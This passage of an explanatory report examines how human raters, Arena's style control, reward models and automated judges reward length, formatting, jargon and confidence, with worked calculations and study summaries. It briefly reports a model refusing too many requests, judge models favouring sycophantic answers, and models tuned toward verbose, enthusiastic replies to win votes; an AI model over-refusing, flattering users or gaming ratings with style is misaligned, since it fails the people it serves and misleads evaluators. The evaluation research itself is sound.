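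Giving every company the same recommendation isn't a mistake if it is right for all of them, and the researchers didn't have companies follow the advice to find out. A forced choice also rules out the qualified answer that a good adviser might give. But when the models were free to avoid the choice, they often recommended both strategies, which the researchers consider risky because it leaves the company without clear priorities. The researchers tested models, not raters, so the study can't show that people prefer fashionable advice or that ratings taught the models to give it.

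The practicality clause in DeepResearchGym's prompt has a gap. A model could advise the screw wholesaler to launch a premium range, and include a budget, a timetable and an example of a manufacturer that succeeded with one. That advice meets every requirement in the prompt because it is concrete, actionable and backed by a real example, but the wholesaler's customers still won't pay more for screws. Requiring examples may even favour fashionable strategies, since written accounts of their successes are probably the easiest to find.

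### The café replies under three criteria

The table shows how the wording affects the scores. An imaginary rater who has never run a business marks the two café replies out of 10. The numbers are invented, but each follows from something in the criterion or the reply.

| Criterion | Learned reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Overall helpfulness | 7 | 7 |
| Insight, without the practicality clause | 7 | 5 |
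| Insight, with the practicality clause | 5 | 6 |

On helpfulness, the learned reply's range and the plain reply's clear first step happen to earn the same total.

The learned reply scores higher on insight because the rater hadn't heard of menu engineering and takes it for a non-obvious idea, while the plain reply looks like common sense. An accountant might reverse these scores, seeing the learned reply as a list of textbook headings and the plain one as making a point many owners miss, that a shop can lose money even during an hour when it has customers.

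With the clause added, the rater asks what "build a loyalty ecosystem" would involve, can't say, and takes two points off the learned reply. The plain reply gains a point for its concrete steps. It gains only one because it gives no example of a café that tried them, and because the DeepResearchGym prompt is written for structured reports that cover several aspects of a question. The cap has no effect because the learned reply started with only 7 points. If the rater applied only the cap from the clause, the learned reply would still win by 7 to 5.

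The writer could also regain the lost points without making the advice more useful. A sentence about a coffee chain whose loyalty app raised sales would provide the real-world example the prompt requires, but it would not help two counter staff build an app.

None of the three criteria would help the rater catch a practical fault that depends on facts not stated in the request. For example, if both employees' contracts guarantee their hours, closing for a quiet hour saves no wages.

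### What an overall score hides

Two models can earn the same overall score with different strengths, some of which matter more to the person asking. In an early example, Ye and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with Vicuna and WizardLM, two small open models trained on GPT-3.5's answers. The small models nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability and on the group of skills that includes insightfulness and completeness, but they were far behind on logic and factual knowledge. An average over all the skills would have shown only a moderate gap.

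All three models are long out of date, but the result suggests that a model can learn to write insightfully before it can get its facts right. Tests of Tülu, another family of open models, also suggested this. Its insightfulness scores nearly stopped improving at 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its logical correctness scores improved much more with the larger versions, which had up to 65 billion.

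Combining separate scores can also hide which of them decided the result. Yamada and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions and added up each answer's scores for clarity, insight and factuality. For each question, they used the answer with the highest total as the good training example and the one with the lowest as the bad example. They could measure factuality only for the 500 questions that came with a record of the pages searchers had clicked on, so the totals for the other 500 included only clarity and insight.

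Each score's contribution can be calculated from their published averages. In the largest training set, the good examples averaged a total of 1.77 and the bad ones 1.17, a difference of 0.60. Clarity accounts for 0.32 of this difference and insight for 0.23, which leaves about 0.05 for factuality. Clarity therefore contributed about six times as much as factuality to this difference, and the prompt for clarity requires an answer to be "structured like an in-depth report". Practical advice could raise the total mainly through the insight score, in which the judge combined it with original synthesis and thought-provoking reframing.

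## What human raters reward in practice

Raters may reward something other than what a rubric's author intended. Some researchers study this by collecting ordinary ratings and looking for features that the highly rated answers share. Others experiment by changing one feature of an answer, such as how confident it sounds, and seeing whether its rating changes.

Ordinary ratings are plentiful but hard to interpret. If longer answers get higher scores, raters may like length itself, or the longer answers may be better. An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing some raters a short answer and others the same answer with padding.

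### Length and formatting in ordinary ratings

The PRISM dataset, in which Ghafouri and colleagues found people scoring the same exchange differently, also shows which features go with high scores. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 PRISM responses from 21 models, which 1,396 people rated in late 2023. Each person wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and scored each answer from 1 to 100.

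The researchers compared answers only within a conversation, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the result. They also allowed for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. They then estimated how many points went with a one-standard-deviation increase in each of 12 features, with the other features held equal. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of a quantity.) These are six of the 12:

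| Feature of the answer | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, but it rarely determined a rating by itself. The best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, almost ten times the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in length. Adding all 12 features raised the share of variation the analysis explained from 19.5% to 25.6%.

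The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words. Among answers that short, a longer one may be longer just because it includes an explanation. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether people would prefer a 900-word answer to a 600-word one.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still had an advantage, but only 1.84 points per standard deviation of length. Some of the larger figure may therefore come from other differences between models' answers that the 12 features didn't capture.

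### What people say they want

Before chatting, PRISM participants rated how much they cared about seven qualities they would later judge in the answers. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89. The survey didn't ask about length or formatting, which turned out to matter at least as much as the text measures of the qualities it did ask about.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who put more weight on a quality in the survey also rewarded it more in their ratings. They first measured each quality from the text. For factuality, they counted numbers and capitalised words, which are often names. By these measures, stated priorities made no detectable difference (the average effect was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08).

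The result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of each model. People who said they cared about creativity, for example, gave relatively high ratings to models that others found creative. The average effect across the seven qualities was now 0.93 points.

So people did apply their priorities, but they seem to have judged qualities such as factuality and helpfulness by impression. They perceived longer answers as more factual, and answers with lists and headings as more helpful. Nobody checked the facts, so these impressions may have been right. But an impressive-sounding answer could get a high score this way from someone who wants accuracy.

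Asking raters to explain their choices wouldn't necessarily reveal whether length influenced them. When participants gave reasons for choosing an answer, the reasons closely matched how well they thought it did on each quality but had little connection with its measured length. A café voter who says "I chose the more informative reply" may be describing their impression accurately without knowing what produced it.

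Concrete requests about length were more revealing. In their written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. These figures include only requests found by text-matching rules, which missed most indirect requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so the comments could be used to predict later scores. If the trend continued in a straight line, someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight.

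Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the preference for longer answers varied from person to person. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants would prefer the shorter answer when the other features are equal. However, a median of six conversations per person was too few to identify those participants reliably.

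### Confidence, structure and expert raters

A word count can't measure confidence. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, therefore asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two answers showed more of a given trait, and then checked whether people had voted for that answer. They summarise the match in a number they call strength:

strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

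Agreement is how often the vote went to the answer with more of the trait. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly had more of it. A strength of 0 means the trait doesn't help predict the vote, and 1 means it always predicts the winner. For example, if one answer in every pair is more verbose and that answer wins 58% of the time, verbosity has a strength of 0.16.

That verbosity figure comes from 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11, and confidence and the use of examples 0.10 each. Conciseness scored −0.09, so people tended to vote against it. These scores aren't independent, because a more structured answer is usually also less concise. The correctness score also relies on Gemini's ratings of factual accuracy.

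Voters leaned slightly against answers that admitted uncertainty (−0.05) and answers that ended with a follow-up question (−0.03). This bears on practicality because a good adviser who didn't know whether a café was losing money on rent or wages would probably do both. The effects are tiny, though, and some of the questions may have been routine offers of more help.

Experts shared these preferences but held them less strongly. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert votes, and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert votes. Structure and formal language showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If one answer in every pair was more verbose, these figures would mean that experts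 chose it about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. Using experts instead of non-experts would weaken the association with length but not remove it. Experts may have had good reasons to prefer the longer answers, so the association might not need to be removed entirely.

Findeis and colleagues used the same method to compare the public version of Llama 4 Maverick with the version that Meta entered on Arena in 2025. They gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had answered, then compared the replies. The Arena version was more verbose in almost every pair, with a strength of 0.97. It also used more bold and italic text (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95). Meta ended up with these traits when it customised the model for human preference, but that doesn't prove that voters wanted any of them.

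### How style control works

Arena's operators wanted to know how much of a model's score came from such features. The post in which Li and colleagues introduced style control, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), came from the research group that then ran the leaderboard. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula as follows:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × length + c₂ × lists + c₃ × headings + c₄ × bold

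The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. They are 0 when the chances are equal. Each feature is measured as the relative difference between the two answers, rescaled so that the coefficients, c₁ to c₄, can be compared. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone.

LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the calculation:

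| Features in the calculation | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong and one's answer is one standard deviation longer, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.249). On Arena's scale, this equals about 43 points, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. The same advantage in lists raises the chance only to about 51%.

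In the second row, which leaves out length, lists appear more than three times as valuable as in the first. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so much of that apparent value comes from length. The apparent value of length may likewise come from something nobody measured, such as completeness.

After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th in the overall ranking and GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the ranking for difficult prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first in both rankings.

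The Interconnects post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at individual battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini probably won votes because it often used lists and line breaks and because Claude refused too many requests. Style control can adjust for the lists, but it doesn't adjust for refusals and probably shouldn't, because a refusal gives the person nothing to use.

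### A worked example, and what the correction can remove

Suppose a model wins 58% of its battles against a rival, its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and that extra length adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning.

The odds of winning are 58 to 42, or about 1.38, which has a natural logarithm of about 0.32. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.07. Converting back gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.07)), or about 52%, so the adjustment removes most of the model's lead.

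The correction can also reverse a result. If the model had won only 54% of the battles, its log-odds would have been 0.16. Subtracting 0.25 gives −0.09, a corrected win rate of about 48%, which puts the rival with the shorter answers ahead.

Whether 52% is a fairer figure than 58% depends on why the longer answers won. If an answer is longer because it includes more advice, such as a warning to a café owner to check the lease before cutting hours, voters who choose it for that warning also raise the coefficient for length. The correction then removes the model's credit for the warning.

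If 0.15 of the 0.25 came from useful content and 0.10 from the look of a longer answer, the analyst should subtract only 0.10, which would leave a win rate of about 56%. The analyst can't tell from the votes alone how to divide the 0.25, so LMSYS called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

### Current practice

Arena still uses style control in 2026. Its researchers Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* But it may not suit every kind of task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation the default again for its search leaderboard. That suggests style control was already the default for at least some of its other leaderboards.

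Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found similar tastes among users of the company's own chat application, 89% of whom had a college degree. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, lost 20%, and tied the rest. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting instead.

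Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, though slower answers could also have been better in ways the company didn't measure. If Scale AI is right, a delay alone can make an answer seem more impressive.

### Changing how confident an answer sounds

Experiments avoid some of these problems. In an early one, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave models hidden instructions about tone. One asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer, another for a cautious, uncertain one, a third for long words and technical terms, "as if you are an expert", and a fourth for language suited to a child. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and answering "how to" questions. The models included Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, both now long out of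 date.

One group of paid raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 for quality. A second group marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to compare the raters' error counts with more careful ones.

Raters missed many factual errors, more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertive wording seems to have made errors harder to notice.

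The invented model of a polished, faulty answer and a plain, sound one didn't account for the possibility that confident wording can make fewer raters notice the fault. In that model, the votes split evenly when about 40% of raters noticed it. If confident wording cut that share to 20%, the plain answer would win only about 45% of votes.

The evidence on jargon was weaker. Answers with complex language got slightly higher quality scores, but complexity didn't significantly change how many factual errors raters reported. The researchers themselves found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, so raters would have had some reason to trust those answers more. Bharadwaj and colleagues later ran a more direct test, collecting human votes on answers they had deliberately padded, made vague or filled with jargon.

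Across all the answers, quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Although these figures come from an experiment, they don't establish causation. Good answers may sound more assertive because their content is more definite, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the direction of causation.

Besides changing the tone, asking for caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison of error counts, but instructing a model is still less precise than having an editor rewrite the same advice in two styles. Their error checks may also have been biased, since they knew what they were testing.

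### When an explanation makes a wrong answer look usable

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) controlled the content more tightly and asked people directly whether an answer was actionable. The researchers showed 308 American adults answers to difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answers supposedly came from a model called Theta, but the researchers had prepared them with ChatGPT and Perplexity.

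Some of Theta's answers were right and others wrong. Each came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants saw every combination, gave their own final answer to each question, and rated Theta's response for actionability from 1 to 7.

| What came with the answer | Actionability when right | Actionability when wrong | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
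|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 | 2.9 | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 5.1 | 5.3 | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 4.9 | 4.6 | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 6.1 | 5.6 | 80% | 77% |

A wrong answer with an explanation scored 5.3 for actionability, about twice as high as a correct answer without one. An explanation also made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. About 28% said they would ask a follow-up question after an explained answer, compared with 71% after a correct answer without an explanation.

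People agreed with wrong answers at a high rate partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot test. The wrong answers to these questions often looked more plausible than the right ones. People can also reasonably rate an answer higher when it includes an explanation, because the explanation gives them something to check.

In this experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by almost 5 when Theta was wrong. At those rates, explanations would improve accuracy on average as long as the model was right more than about 30% of the time. But the actionability ratings hardly helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, so an evaluator who saw only a score above 5 wouldn't know whether the answer was right.

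Sources helped more, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Some said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations were self-contradictory. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other wrong answers with explanations, so some readers caught the contradictions, but most in this study didn't.

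The questions were trivia, and participants only had to choose an answer. A café owner might read advice about their own livelihood more carefully. Still, the experiment shows that people can rate an answer as highly actionable when acting on it would be a mistake.

### Advice that sounds like a doctor's

The evidence so far suggests that people like more detailed answers, but some participants in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) took brevity as a sign of competence. In July 2024, the researchers showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore, India, pairs of invented medical chats about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in each pair made the same diagnosis. One followed clinical guidelines, such as advising rest and fluids for the cold. The other recommended what many Indian doctors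 prescribe in practice, such as antibiotics, which don't work against a cold.

Of the 100 participants, 54 chose the less accurate chatbot in at least two of the three cases, a majority small enough to be due to chance. The difference by education was much clearer, as 64% of people with a university degree preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those with less education.

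Several participants praised the other chatbot for sounding like a doctor. They associated competence with short, directive advice, and one found a chatbot less believable when it offered the patient options. Another liked hearing "a big medicine name". The study can't show that brevity itself won votes, because these are only the reasons people gave and the researchers didn't vary brevity separately from the treatment. It does show that people can read the same feature in opposite ways, so a list of options may look thorough to one person and indecisive to another.

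Plain, concrete advice in the study could also be impractical. "Take this antibiotic once a day for five days" is easy to follow, but the antibiotic wouldn't cure the cold. Still, some participants dismissed rest as doing nothing, and one asked why anyone would take time off work to be told to rest. Raters can therefore overvalue an answer for giving them something definite to do, as well as for sounding learned.

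In a second phase, Raghunath and colleagues added a short note to the accurate chatbot's advice. For the cold, the note explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. This time, 85 of 100 new participants preferred the accurate chatbot. The explanation seems to have helped people accept unfamiliar advice, though some still liked the other chatbot for being "short and crisp".

The less accurate chatbot's answers never included an explanation. Some participants said they could check the reasoning, but one said that including it showed the chatbot was educated. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations also made wrong answers more persuasive, so a confident argument for antibiotics might have won back some of the votes.

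### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies polish and practicality separately in advice that people need. Chen and colleagues propose varying an answer's qualities independently of its surface features and asking people what they want before they see any answers. Adding practical faults to this design would test whether raters prefer impressive answers to usable ones.

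Researchers could recruit people with real problems, such as café owners, and record their circumstances in detail. For each owner, an experienced adviser would write one sound reply and one with a practical fault, such as a step that needs more staff than the café has. Wu and Aji built a set of deliberately flawed answers for *Style Over Substance*, though for a different purpose. An editor would then write each reply in plain and in scholarly language, at two lengths, without changing the advice, which gives eight versions per owner. Other advisers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, would check that the sound versions were workable and that rewriting hadn't added or removed any useful content.

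Each owner would vote on a random pair of replies to their own question. Paid annotators and business experts would vote on the same pairs, some of them with the owner's circumstances in front of them and others with only the request. Three comparisons would then answer most of the question:

- Two sound replies, one plain and one learned, would show how much learned language is worth when the content is the same.
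- A sound reply and a faulty one in the same style would show how often voters notice the fault, and whether they notice it less in learned language.
- A sound plain reply and a faulty learned one would show which wins when the two qualities conflict.

This wouldn't require an unusual number of votes. If learned language had as large an effect as LMSYS estimated for length, about 500 independent votes on the first comparison would probably be enough to detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.1 on the log-odds scale would take about 3,000. Detecting a change in how often people notice faults would take more, but Arena has collected over nine million votes. It would be harder to write matched replies and find enough people with a real stake in the advice.

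Arena's trust in people who ask their own questions would look justified if owners usually chose the sound, plain reply over the faulty, learned-sounding one, at least for faults they can recognise. If they usually chose the learned-sounding reply, Surge's criticism would hold even for voters with good reason to read carefully. If owners caught faults that annotators missed, but annotators who could see the owner's circumstances did as well as the owners, evaluators could fix much of the problem by giving raters more information about the person who asked.

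## Whether automated judges exaggerate human tastes

Reward models and automated judges often score answers in people's place. They would only repeat people's mistakes if they shared people's tastes exactly, but would add new ones if they exaggerated those tastes or had some of their own. Win rates wouldn't reveal the new mistakes. To find out which is happening, researchers need to have people and models judge the same pairs of answers, ideally pairs whose answers differ in only one respect.

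### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of this kind for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They chose five features that chat models tend to overuse: length, structure (lists instead of paragraphs), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with users or flattering them) and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a subject without saying much about any of them). The learned café reply is vague in this sense and full of jargon.

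For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to amplify that feature. In the paper's example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also accidentally change other things, such as the rhythm of the sentences. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each amplified answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites, since any accidental changes should appear in both.

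The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena users. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

Three people voted on each pair. They could call a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing. Most were paid participants in the United States and Britain, but three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions needed specialist knowledge.

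The researchers summarised the results with two measures. Skew is how often a judge prefers the amplified answer, and miscalibration is how often the judge disagrees with the human majority:

skew = pairs in which the judge prefers the amplified answer / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the judge and the human majority disagree / all pairs

Suppose people choose the jargon-heavy answer in two pairs out of ten and a model chooses it in five. The model's skew is 50%, and people's is 20%. If the model's five pairs include both of the pairs where people chose jargon, it disagrees with them on three pairs, so its miscalibration is 30%. If they include neither, its miscalibration is 70%. A perfect judge would have a miscalibration of zero and the same skew as people, which is 20% in this example.

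### Where the models and people disagreed

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork. The table gives the averages.

| Amplified feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Models disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
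| Sycophancy | Slightly less than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |

Across all five features, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. (The limit for length in the table follows from this average.) The paper's agreement statistics imply that about 22% of individual human votes also went against the majority, so the reward models disagreed with it nearly twice as often as a typical rater.

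In judging structure, people and models favored lists about equally, and the models agreed with the majority more reliably than a typical individual did.

On pairs that tested jargon, the reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than random choice would. A judge that picked the jargon-heavy answer at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with people about 49% of the time. The models' choices on these pairs therefore carried no useful information about what people preferred. A rule that always rejected the jargon-heavy answer would have disagreed with people on only 21% of pairs.

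Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three chat models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as automated judges. The models disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The human raters in this study were judging replies to opinions that someone else had expressed, although people who share a user's opinion may still enjoy hearing it confirmed.

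The human votes also help explain why longer answers score higher in ordinary ratings, such as those in the PRISM dataset. When the extra words added little, people chose the shorter answer two times out of three. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for length is a preference for what longer answers usually contain. People also rejected jargon, which is evidence against the view that learned vocabulary impresses raters. In the invented model of a polished, faulty answer and a plain, sound one, polish added 0.4 to every rater's score for an answer. These votes imply that the figure for jargon alone should be negative.

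That evidence has limits. Only 91 of the jargon pairs had a clear majority, and people chose the jargon in 19 of them, so the true share could plausibly be between 13 and 29%. GPT-4o was instructed to use "advanced jargon" for a technical audience, which probably made its answers contain more jargon than most that people see. Participants also saw the two versions side by side, differing only in jargon, and had to explain their choices. An Arena voter who skims two quite different answers is less likely to notice that one is padded.

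The vagueness result is the most relevant to practicality but also the least reliable. The three authors who voted knew the study's purpose. In the one example the paper prints at length, the vague version is also split into labelled points, such as "Ongoing Challenges", so the reward models may have been responding partly to its structure.

### How a small lean becomes a firm rule

Reward models are trained on human choices, yet they are much more tolerant of jargon than people are. To find out why, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. Raters had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it.

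A lean this small can have a large effect because many comparisons count only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model learned to add a fixed bonus for jargon. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.18 would reproduce the raters' choices, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.18)) is about 54.4%. If the model scored two café replies with the same instructions, one in plain language and one in jargon, their scores would differ only by the bonus. The model would predict that about 54% of raters prefer the jargon version, which matches its training data. But the jargon version would score higher every time, so it would win 100% of such comparisons.

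The same calculation gives a bonus of 0.64 for structure. The reward models' 89.5% skew for structure fits this account well, but their 47.5% skew for jargon doesn't. A fixed bonus would have pushed the jargon skew close to 100%, so the models can't have learned a simple preference for technical words. Instead, they seem never to have learned people's dislike of needless technical words.

They would have little opportunity to learn it from ordinary training pairs. Technical terms probably appear most often in answers to technical questions, where they belong, and the answer that uses them may also be more accurate. If a rater picks that answer for its accuracy, the training data records only that the rater chose it. People may also notice jargon less when two answers differ in many other ways, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest.

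The researchers also measured the correlation between each feature and winning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. On average, then, amplifying a feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer and the reward model clearly more likely to choose it. Both averages combine very different cases, and people's liking for structure offsets some of their dislike of jargon.

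### Teaching a reward model to dislike jargon

If the training data doesn't isolate needless jargon, developers can add examples that do. Bharadwaj and colleagues chose training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. Developers can then train a reward model further on these pairs, in which only the losing answer has the feature.

The repair reduced the models' disagreement with people most on the features where it had been highest, by 17 points for jargon and nearly 23 for vagueness. Average disagreement across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while the models' results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

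After the repair, the models chose the longer answer 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people on length fell by only about 3 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The repair did little to help them identify which long answers people would reject. The repaired models also disagreed with people slightly more on structure and sycophancy, which they had not favoured more than people did before the repair, though chance could explain those changes too.

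A blanket penalty on length or technical language could lower the scores of useful answers, since an engineer who asks about a bearing failure needs the technical terms and a café owner with a complicated lease needs a long answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several reward models trained to have no length bias had overcorrected for length.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and warns that correcting one bias at a time can shift the pressure to another. It also notes that reward models treat confidence as a sign of quality, a bias that none of the five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* captures.

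### Benchmarks that relied on automated judges

A biased judge can distort a leaderboard. AlpacaEval, an early benchmark, used a language model to compare each chat model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the evaluator fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. The evaluator then estimates the win rate at equal length, as in Arena's style control. The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

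The judge probably liked length considerably more than Arena's voters did, because removing the whole effect of length from its ranking brought the two rankings closer together. The voters liked longer answers too, and Arena hadn't yet introduced style control. If the judge had liked length only as much as they did, the rankings should have moved apart. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) objected more broadly that the judges in such benchmarks put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

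A more recent dataset allows a direct estimate of how much judges overrate length. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to "how" and "why" questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to predict the human choice on a test sample of about 1,400 pairs. Each model was right 68 or 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

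When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to choose the longer answer. GPT-4o did so in 248 of its 419 disagreements, Gemini in 248 of 432, and Llama in 232 of 431, which is close enough to half to be chance. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in five to six more pairs per hundred than people did. That is a real exaggeration, but it explains only a small part of GPT-4o's disagreement with people. Even if its disagreements had been split equally between longer and shorter answers, it would still have disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs.

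Jahan and colleagues also found that the judges were sensitive to spelling. When the researchers altered characters in key words but kept the answers readable, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to roughly 62%. A person might also think less of a misspelt answer, but nobody collected new human votes on the altered text.

The café question wouldn't have qualified for this dataset, which excludes requests for personal advice and recommendations. Most of the human preferences in it are inferred from comment scores. A reply counts as preferred if it scored higher than another reply despite being posted later. The dataset is good evidence about explanations, but it can't show whether judges recognise advice that suits the person who asked.

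### Newer judges punish padding

The judges in those tests are now old, and studies from 2026 report different results for length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released that spring. On MT-Bench, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge. The researchers concluded that the bias toward longer answers had become small, but cautioned that they had used only one set of judging instructions.

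Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. He gave five judges pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, although both had shown almost no correlation with length in the other study. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter version.

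The expanded pairs are the better test of bias. In MT-Bench's natural pairs, longer answers may be better or worse for many other reasons, which can hide a preference for length. The judges did respond to more than word count, though. When Soumik cut answers short, leaving them incomplete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested more recent judges and padded either the better or the worse answer in each pair. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after padding than when the researchers asked the same judge again.

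| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, so a bad answer could win by becoming longer. The 2026 judges rarely did this and instead penalized padding, sometimes enough to make a good answer lose. Lukassen and colleagues count this penalty as a bias because their instructions told the judges to ignore length. But people also tended to reject padded answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, so the newer judges may have moved closer to human taste. Determining whether they penalize padding more than people do would require human votes on the same pairs.

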